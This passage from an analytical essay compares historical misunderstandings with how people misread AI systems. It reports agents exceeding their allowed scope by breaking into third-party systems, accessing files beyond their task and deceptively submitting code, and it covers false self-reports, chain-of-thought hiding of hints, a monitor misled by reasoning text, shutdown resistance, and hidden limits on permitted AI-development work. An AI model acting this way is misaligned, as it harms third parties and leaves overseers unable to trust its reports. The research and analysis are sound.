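| What the hint told the model | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
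| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most on hints that give a professor's opinion. A model may mention the opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. It isn't obvious whether that counts as disclosure, and nobody checked the ratings by hand. The choice of method can therefore affect the score as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's first method, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young thinks the reasons include blunter hints, a looser standard for disclosure and possible changes to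 the model.

Another weakness is that Young compared each hinted answer with a single answer to the same question without the hint. A model whose answers already varied between two options might have switched anyway, in which case there was no influence from the hint to disclose.

The headline rates also leave out the cases in which the hint did not change the answer. The models gave 29,880 answers with the five hints in the table, and Claude judged that 3,115 of them, about one in ten, followed a hint without disclosing it. That is still a lot for anyone hoping to catch hidden influences by reading.

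Someone who sees only the final answer will catch far fewer cases where a hint changed it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 answers that hints had changed, again from 12 downloadable models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4% of these answers, and nowhere in 11.8%. Young found the same gap and describes it as suppression. Brevity could explain much of the gap, since a final answer summarizes the reasoning for the user and leaves most of it out.

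In a related test, researchers put the misleading material into the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserted reasoning reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely mentioned it. They disclosed insertions least often when the inserted text was blatantly out of place. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible insertions fairly often, but extreme ones only 17.9% of the time.

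An appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) offers only weak evidence that the models know what they are leaving out. People had confirmed that 13 solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet each contained a blatantly illogical step that the model did not point out. When the researchers showed the model its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13, but also in 40 of the other 56. A reviewer that objects to most solutions will catch nearly every real error, so this result is little evidence of what the model "knew" when it wrote them.

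### The case for an incomplete account

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that all these tests mistake an incomplete account for a false one. No short text could report everything that influences a model's answer. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still describe other steps the model used.

A hint could change a model's answer directly, or it could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. One experiment separated these effects by taking chains of thought that a model had written under the influence of a hint, but that did not mention it, and attaching them to the same questions without the hint. With the professor hint, the hinted answer became more likely in all three small models tested. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's effect and was not just an excuse added afterwards.

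That counters the claim that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. But a person reading the text would still have the wrong idea of where the answer came from, because it carried the professor's influence without mentioning the professor.

Each model also answered the same question many times, although a user normally reads only one attempt. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor was close to 90%. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and when hints were hidden in data tags or formatting, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. The 90% figure should be treated with caution because only 36% of the mentions reported by the detection program were real, and the program found just 31% of the real ones.

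The practical argument for partial faithfulness is stronger. A supervisor who wants to catch models using stolen answers doesn't need a complete account of their reasoning. By Claude's ratings in the table, models disclosed the stolen-answer hint 79.4% of the time. If a model used stolen answers three times, and each disclosure were independent, the chance that it disclosed none of them would be 0.206³, or less than 1%. Partial disclosure is therefore useful against misconduct that a model repeats and that does limited harm each time, but much less useful when the first offence could do serious harm.

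The arithmetic also depends on the disclosure rate not falling. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models during training for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. At 2%, a supervisor would need to watch about 150 offences to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disclosed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what such models do.

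### What readers see in reasoning text

Even if a chain of thought contains the steps that mattered, a reader still has to recognise them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with school mathematics problems that the models had all solved correctly. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 and had the model regenerate a particular later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, the model had depended on the removed sentence.

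They then showed 80 people, all with university degrees, the reasoning up to a chosen sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences the model had depended on. Each person answered 50 such questions. The average score was 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People who took more time, had a scientific education or had experience with AI did no better. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

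One question was about James, who runs 60-metre sprints. The model had written "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers could choose an earlier sentence that stated the length of the sprints, but the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that remark the model went on to something else.

In this example, the original problem gave the length of the sprints, so the model could still use the number without the sentence that repeated it. When two sentences supply the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so the test oddly counts neither as an influence. A reader may reasonably look for the facts that support a conclusion, but that is different from looking for what makes the model write a certain sentence next.

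The result shows that readers can't tell from the text what leads a model from one sentence to the next, but it doesn't prove that they misjudge why the model reached its final answer. A supervisor might need to know what led to each step when deciding where an agent's plan went wrong. The difficulty also varies between models. Readers scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

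### Defining a concept and using it

People can misread what a model can do as well as how it does it. Examiners ask a few questions about a concept and infer from the answers whether the test-taker understands the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out when that inference is sound. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A good exam is a small set of questions *S* such that the only interpretation a human might hold that matches *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\* itself.

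A small set of questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and every haiku wrong. But a model may hold an interpretation that no human would, so it can answer all the test questions correctly and still get others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend. Unlike with Quine's rival translations, the right question can reveal the difference between the model's interpretation and the correct one.

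The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed about 40% of the time when asked either to produce an example to order or to edit one. When they only had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The reported failure rate for that task is 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

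The comparison with people is the weak point. Many students can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy but fail to spot it in a story. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the whole test to people. They did try a stricter exam that required several correct uses as well as the definition, and it improved predictions only modestly. The models they tested are now old, and the failure rates will have changed. The logical point still holds for newer models, since a test designed around human mistakes covers only those mistakes.

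### Getting easy questions right every time

Recent models do much better on single questions, so testers have to look harder for failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families, each with four versions that test the same skill with different details. Every model answered each question six times.

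The researchers used these six answers to calculate how often a model would be right on all of four tries. If it got *c* of the six right, the chance that four picked at random are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*. With five right out of six, that is 5/15, or one in three. The researchers then multiplied the results for the four versions to get the chance that all 16 answers would be correct. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right.

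| What the model has to do | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer one question correctly once | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| Answer it correctly four times out of four | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| Do the same for all four versions | 92.4% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, got a given question right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, and most of the drop came from changing the details. A user who tried one version a hundred times would learn very little about how the model would do on the next. In one family of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together produced 11. Claude Opus 5.5 also varied from one try to the next, and some of its failures were refusals to answer harmless questions.

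A model that solves a famous riddle may have reasoned it out or may be repeating the known solution. A tester can alter a key detail so that reasoning and repetition would give different answers. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version or accepted a false premise instead of reading the question as written. In another 42 responses, mostly from the smallest models, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

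These figures aren't failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of slightly older models had got wrong. The researchers also didn't test people for consistency. On a single try without a calculator, people got 90.8% of the original versions right, below the best models' average, and a person who had to answer 16 in a row might do worse than the models did.

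The comparison with people is more useful for deciding what to test. Before the researchers removed the questions that too many people failed, people did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures. The models showed the opposite pattern, and mistakes in reading images made up 73% of their wrong answers. Across 19 types of task, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (correlation −0.64). So a manager who checks a model mainly on problems that people find difficult will tend to test it where it is strongest.

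## Reports from real AI use and testing

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests that their developers believed were contained. The developers had to explain why, relying mainly on what the models had done and written. Anthropic's own researchers replaced the company's first explanation after about six weeks.

### An internet connection nobody knew about

Developers often use capture-the-flag exercises to test how much a model could help a hacker. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a piece of secret text, the flag. On 30 July Anthropic reported that in three such exercises, built by the testing firm Irregular, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.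 Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the public versions' safeguards against hacking.

The logs show that Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, to get its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside machines installed it instead, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its user records and deleted an account. When the test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine, the model broke into a neighbouring system while looking for it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and then got into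 a third party's machine.

| Model | What its written reasoning assumed | Did the testers share the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | Yes, they also thought it could reach nothing real |
| Internal research model | It was in a sealed copy of the internet, among other contestants' targets | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | No, they thought the target was fictional |
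| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Largely |

Mythos 5 and its testers both wrongly believed that the model could not harm anyone outside the test. This was a shared false premise rather than a working misunderstanding. For most of the run, if a tester had stopped the model and asked where it was, it would have said it was in a simulation, and the tester would have agreed. To discover the mistake, the testers needed to check the network.

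With Opus 4.7 there were two interpretations. When Anthropic's researchers later paused the log at various points and asked whether the company was real, 89% of the model's answers were yes. A tester who had asked this during the run would probably have discovered the problem at once.

The prompts also didn't list which systems the models were allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 treated the company's site as a permitted target because the site was reachable from the exercise network and the name matched. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another misconfiguration, and it tried seven more times. Someone who saw only its later break-in could have thought it had refused to give up.

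### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. This was consistent with what Mythos 5 wrote, since it repeatedly said it was in a simulation. In September, after its researchers had tested the explanation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

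Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time and asked whether each came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of them real. During the incident, the original model had clearly treated the evidence as real in three cases, about 1%. In one of them, it wrote that a site's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that the original often didn't address.

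The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the systems were real. If the model was acting on a belief that they were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. With the added signs, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

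The results fit a model that suspects its surroundings may be real but carries on until it is certain, which is roughly what Anthropic means by calling it reckless. They don't show that it secretly knew. Anthropic looked for hidden knowledge with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. But the tool can make things up, and Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own.

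The explanation for Opus 4.7 fit the evidence better. If it attacked the company because it assumed it had permission, more proof that the company was real should have made no difference, and a sign that it lacked permission should have stopped it. In replays, a record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate of action against the site, from 69% to 67%. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions read data without changing it. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

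The one reassuring moment came when the research model recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic drew attention to this in July, but cautioned that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*). Replays from that moment showed the caution was justified, because the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

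The assumption of a simulation may have come from training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so the assumption was correct in those environments and the model had little reason to drop it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no single cause, however, and such excuses became rarer as training went on.

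This kind of behaviour can also occur without a mistaken belief about the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

The model's explanation of its own actions also misled an automatic monitor. Anthropic's researchers ran the Mythos 5 log through a monitor meant to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the commands and their results.

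### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In their test, ExploitGym, a model must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Early accounts gave the agents a simple motive. The Decoder reported that they broke in "to steal solutions for a cybersecurity benchmark", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said they were seeking information they needed to complete an evaluation.

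METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent logs and more than 70,000 messages and files. These show that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack. METR inferred the agents' motive for the attack.

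Its best evidence is the order of events. About 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym targets were impossible to attack in the required way. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. An agent aiming only for the right answer could have stopped there. But the instructions said that other methods would fail, and the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark. They expected an automatic scorer to read their logs and reject any flag they had obtained by another method. Most of their joint work over the next two days went into getting past this scorer, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

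As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had. They had misread the test and spent much of their effort defeating a nonexistent check.

METR also had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' logs. At least 86 were therefore interested in both, so these counts don't show which mattered more. When the classifiers picked a main motive for each agent, they chose understanding or getting at the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or logs for about 30%.

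Other explanations fit some of the same behaviour. The analysing agents found a general interest in infrastructure or passwords in 66 of the 100, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help the group in 21. Many participants had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One of the attack's main coordinators hoped to find other agents' logs and wrote that even failed attempts "could have novel exploration".

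METR wrote only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. It added that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart and that its staff had not had time to check the classifications carefully. The analysis relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model tended to describe events from the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

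METR could not replay the incident as Anthropic's researchers had done, because OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95% of the agents. Someone with access to that model could have fully described the scorer to a new group of agents and watched what they did. The description would have removed the reason to attack Hugging Face for agents that mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked, but not for agents looking for solutions. Even without this test, METR's account is better than the early one because it explains why agents that already had the flags went on to attack, though the 60% figure is much less certain.

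The agents understood what they were allowed to do. METR found strong evidence that they often recognised their behaviour as unintended. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the logs found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### What models write about their training

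A model's written reasoning is sometimes about its own training. Anthropic found that during training, Mythos 5 sometimes settled on one answer but gave a different one that it guessed was in the answer key. This happened in 15.5% of the training episodes that Anthropic's researchers flagged for mild forms of biased reasoning.

It would be harder to identify the motive of a model that gave a better reason for doing the same thing. Suppose a model writes that it will give the expected answer, though it thinks another is right, to keep training from weakening its honesty. The record would show that the argument came before the answer, but not that it led to the answer. The model might have given the answer only to score well. Researchers could test this by removing the passage about honesty, much as tests of faithfulness vary planted hints. If the model gave the expected answer just as often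 without the passage, that would be evidence against the explanation that it was protecting its honesty.

Even if the argument did lead to the answer, the answer could be interpreted in two ways. The model may care about what its developers want, or it may protect whatever goals it currently has. Both lead to the same behaviour unless training has given the model a goal the developers would like to remove. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to give a model such a goal, make clear that the developers don't want it, and see whether the model still protects it.

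A model's written thoughts can affect what it does. When Anthropic's researchers inserted a sentence into the research model's reasoning saying that its surroundings were real, it backed away from its target in every replay, but it never did so when the inserted sentence said they were simulated. However, an inserted sentence may be a stronger and clearer influence than the model's own passing thoughts.

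OpenAI studied models that reasoned at length about how their developers might be testing or scoring them, and found their written thoughts hard to interpret. In some scenarios, its researchers struggled to tell whether a model even thought it was in training. A model can also identify the setting correctly but misjudge what its developers want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that it will be rewarded for following them.

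### A limit that customers could not see

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had limited Claude Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as help with the software that trains them. The announcement appeared in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models and their testing. Users could see when the safeguards for cybersecurity or biology applied, but these new ones would "not be visible to the user". An engineer who had used Claude for months might reasonably assume that it was doing its best unless it refused or displayed a notice, and for this kind of work that was no longer a safe assumption.

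An engineer who switched to Fable 5 and got a poor answer would probably have blamed the prompt or the difficulty of the problem. People in the game with Marvin saw each loss immediately and could learn from it, but the engineer would have had no such immediate feedback. Giving the older model the same request might have revealed the change, if the engineer had thought to try it.

Anthropic soon modified the limit, as the newsletter *Behold Mythos!* reported. In a revised card, Anthropic describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model instead, and no longer treats this safeguard as different in kind from the others. The original policy was public, so a customer who read the card knew about it. The card doesn't identify anyone who lost time or money because of the limit, so the harm to this engineer is hypothetical.

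### Which cases come to light, and who reports them

We can't tell from these incidents how often people misinterpret AI models. They were discovered because the models left traces in other people's systems or because somebody looked for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and missed the fourth incident. It later searched 481 million logs for signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious, but that search would have missed a model that misread an ordinary instruction and quietly did the wrong thing.

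The break-ins also happened in tests where models were instructed to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but its simulations are only partly reassuring. In ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Researchers designed these tasks to provoke the behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in normal work.

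Anthropic investigated its own models, chose the tests and relied heavily on AI to grade the results. Its September conclusion was more damaging to Claude's reputation than its July one, which is a reason to take it seriously. Anthropic also published the full log of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to an investigation by METR. But it has an interest in presenting the faults as familiar and less common in its newer models. A developer might also welcome the attention that a dangerous-sounding model attracts, and Constellation Research asked in its headline whether the disclosure was "Real worry or marketing?"

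OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in when drafting, but stood by its conclusions. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI's own technical report has a section on agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour.

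## How far the historical comparison applies to AI

Every feature that helped explain the historical cases has some counterpart in the use of AI, but few work the same way. The comparison is weakest where it depends on the other party being human. It works best when it gives a firm something to check.

### Need and power

With AI, the dependence is mostly one-sided. A firm that depends on an agent has a reason to ignore its strange behaviour, as Korea ignored a doubtful letter. As far as anyone knows, the agent loses nothing if the firm stops using it. The agent's developer needs customers, so it will want to fix a fault that many of them notice, but it has less reason to look for one that nobody has noticed.

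This also removes a common way of discovering a misunderstanding. Menelik and the Māori chiefs protested because the other side's interpretation of a treaty harmed their interests. When a user misinterprets a model, the misinterpretation usually harms only the user, so nobody on the other side has a reason to object.

People hold nearly all the formal power over an agent, since they can stop it or replace it. But in the historical cases trouble often followed a shift in power, and an agent gains power when somebody gives it more access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let them. An agent on a user's own computer normally runs with that user's privileges, so it can delete whatever the user can. Nobody in New Zealand could control when settlers would outnumber Māori, but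 a firm decides when to give an agent more access and can test it first.

### Separate spheres, corrections and brokers

Bohannan's condition, that the two systems stay apart, hardly holds for an agent that works in its user's own folders. Of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 207 described harm done by an agent or a demonstrated attack, and 42% of these involved files or secrets outside the project the agent was working on. People rarely post about sessions in which nothing goes wrong, so the figure describes failures rather than ordinary use. A sandbox, which limits the files a program can reach, restores some separation, but it also blocks legitimate work, and users who get tired of this turn it off.

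Permission prompts look like the frequent small corrections that may have helped some of the human arrangements last. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. That rate alone doesn't show that users approve without reading, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But when a research firm replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share who rejected it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not risking their own files. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that people stop reading the prompts.

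Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work. People may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or they may have more opinions about plans. The Mexican lawsuits had another advantage over both kinds of review, because the person who sued already knew they had lost a field.

A correction may not last, either. In 28 of the 290 reports, the software had shortened a long session, which removed the user's instruction from the text the model was working from.

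That software is a broker. It adds its own instructions to the user's, carries out the model's commands and determines what the user sees. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents 500 harmless tasks that offered a chance to overstep, for instance by deleting a file the user had not mentioned. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of tasks when it ran in a program called OpenHands and in 27.7% in Claude Code. The researchers tested the agents with permission checks disabled, so these aren't rates for normal use. But a firm that had used the model only in OpenHands could easily have credited the model with caution that came from the program.

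When the user reads only an agent's report, the agent is also the broker for its own work. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent had reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time. A second language model could explain what the first one did, but it would be another broker. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) suggests making the explainer compare the chosen action with the next-best one, though nobody has tested this. A simpler safeguard, drawn from the Tsushima reforms, is a record that the broker can't alter, which a computer's file system can keep.

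### Repair

Forty per cent of the file incidents with a known outcome caused at least some permanent loss. Another 29% took substantial work to put right, and 31% were easy to undo. To limit such damage, Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, though this can't help with a leaked password. They tested it on 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, and the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent treated the damage as part of the task, so only the user's review could catch it.

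Developers can also retrain the model, which no king or governor could do to an ally, but retraining is less precise than it sounds. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), training for one narrow task may change what a model refuses elsewhere. A fix may also remove the behaviour that people saw but leave an influence that returns when someone rephrases the request or trains the model further.

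### Differences that make AI harder to interpret

Bohannan could rely on a common humanity, since an official and a Tiv elder both knew what it was to owe a debt or lose a child. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that machines form different concepts from ours, even where the same word seems to fit. They cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that surprised the best human players. But people can still come to understand concepts that differ from their own. Other researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

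Their remedy is to coin new words for machine concepts. If researchers find a unit in a network that responds to positive and negative language, they should give it a new label instead of calling it "sentiment", because the familiar word makes them more likely to see what they expect. This is good advice where a shared word hides a difference, as "chief" did. But new words can also be misinterpreted. The Tiv title *tyo-or* may well have been a new coinage, and officials still translated it as "clan-head".

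One objection is that the difference will shrink as models learn from more human text. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman abilities will widen it. Both could happen, with models coming closer to us on everyday matters and moving away in advanced mathematics.

AI models are trained to please human judges, who number in the tens of thousands according to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). This training adds a difficulty that Bohannan never faced. A Tiv chief on a government salary also had reasons to seem agreeable, but he had grown up among people who wanted other things from him.

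Many people also use copies of the same model. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), an anthropologist's review of the assumptions behind AI, compares this lack of variety to German scientific forestry. Foresters planted a single crop of timber in straight rows. Yields rose at first, but the forests proved more vulnerable to storms and disease, and the damage took generations to show.

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of wrongful deletions. Two reviewers who err independently will both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but two copies of one model may both miss nearly 20%. But a fault that one firm finds in a model is also a warning to every other firm that uses it, whereas a trader who had misjudged one chief learned little about the next.

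AI models are also updated often. The closest historical parallel is Amherst, who inherited the French governor's place among the Great Lakes peoples and stopped giving them presents. As the game with Marvin showed, an update that improves a model's average performance can still leave users worse off if its errors occur in different cases. A model's behaviour can also change without an update. In *History Anchors* (2026), four leading models made no unsafe choices in 100 scenarios. When the researchers added one sentence asking for consistency with earlier behaviour, which had been harmful, the same models made unsafe choices 91% to 98% of the time.

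### What researchers can do with a model

An official could not send the same litigants back into a Tiv court thirty times with one detail changed, but researchers can run this kind of test on language models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd answers to real users' requests, proposes causes, edits the request and measures how often the oddity recurs. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code that picks a random number. When the system renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts. The original names had caused the error, rather than an inability to follow the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2.

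Looking inside the models helped much less. The researchers asked another AI to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour, and gave it three tools that translate internal activity into readable terms. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. Similar tools had worked on models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk, so they may be better at finding something foreign to a model than at explaining an ordinary mistake. The study also didn't use the tools to alter the model's internal activity, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had altered Claude's when studying how it does addition.

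Karvonen and colleagues found that two small models had no special insight into themselves either. They trained each model to predict its own behaviour, and it did no better than the other model trained on the same data to predict that behaviour.

Changing one detail of a situation can also settle a dispute about motive, at least in one setting. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a model that sometimes resisted shutdown but stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Resistance varied widely between models and was affected by where the instruction appeared, so the result from one clarified prompt is not enough to explain shutdown resistance in general.

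### Is there another party at all?

Farrell and colleagues would reject the premise of the comparison. They argue that a large model is a technology for using what other people have written, not an agent, and that it is more like a library, a market or a bureaucracy than a foreign people. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through what those applicants wrote. In a later essay, *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

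This is a serious objection to claims about what an AI "thinks" of its users. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an interpretive gap, which can exist whether or not the model thinks anything. The 2025 article also describes models as systems that "simply sample and generate text and images", which fits a chatbot better than it fits agents that spent two days trying to get past a scorer.

Farrell and colleagues' own comparison may be better for some purposes. Buyers rely on prices without understanding production, and usually do well. But before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new, and *AI as social technology* adds that a model may give no sign that it has reached one.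 This prediction is more specific about where to look for divergent cases than anything in the history of treaties.

Schmer-Galunder thinks AI developers can learn from anthropology, partly because of its mistakes. Anthropologists developed many of their concepts to serve colonial governments and mistook one culture's logic for a universal one. She thinks current technical work on AI values is roughly where anthropology was in 1920, when anthropologists were confident and largely unaware of what their classifications did to people.

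Her main argument is that nobody can simply read values off behaviour. She uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a quick contraction of the eyelid, which could be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. Anthropologists tell these apart by living among people for a year or more, which she admits is impractical here. She writes mainly about AI systems misreading people, but the example also applies to people misreading AI systems. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) describes models as a distinct kind of intelligence that compresses and blends the cultures it learned from. If so, neither a foreign people nor a library is a close match.

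### What an analogy can contribute

The seven historical cases can suggest hypotheses about AI, but these need to be tested on AI systems, because the cases alone can't show that an agent will fail, or how often.

Even as a source of hypotheses, history is useful only if it suggests ideas people would not have had anyway. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about tools that read a model's internal activity. They re-examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour, and found that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Much of the history would fail the same test. For example, engineers already know, without studying Amherst, that updates can cause trouble.

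The idea that trouble follows a shift in power is less obvious, because it implies that trouble could begin when an agent gains access to more files, even if the agent itself has not changed. Researchers could test this at firms that widened access at different times by comparing the rate of unwanted actions per task before and after. If the rate stayed the same, they should drop the idea for AI agents, even if it fits the history of New Zealand well.

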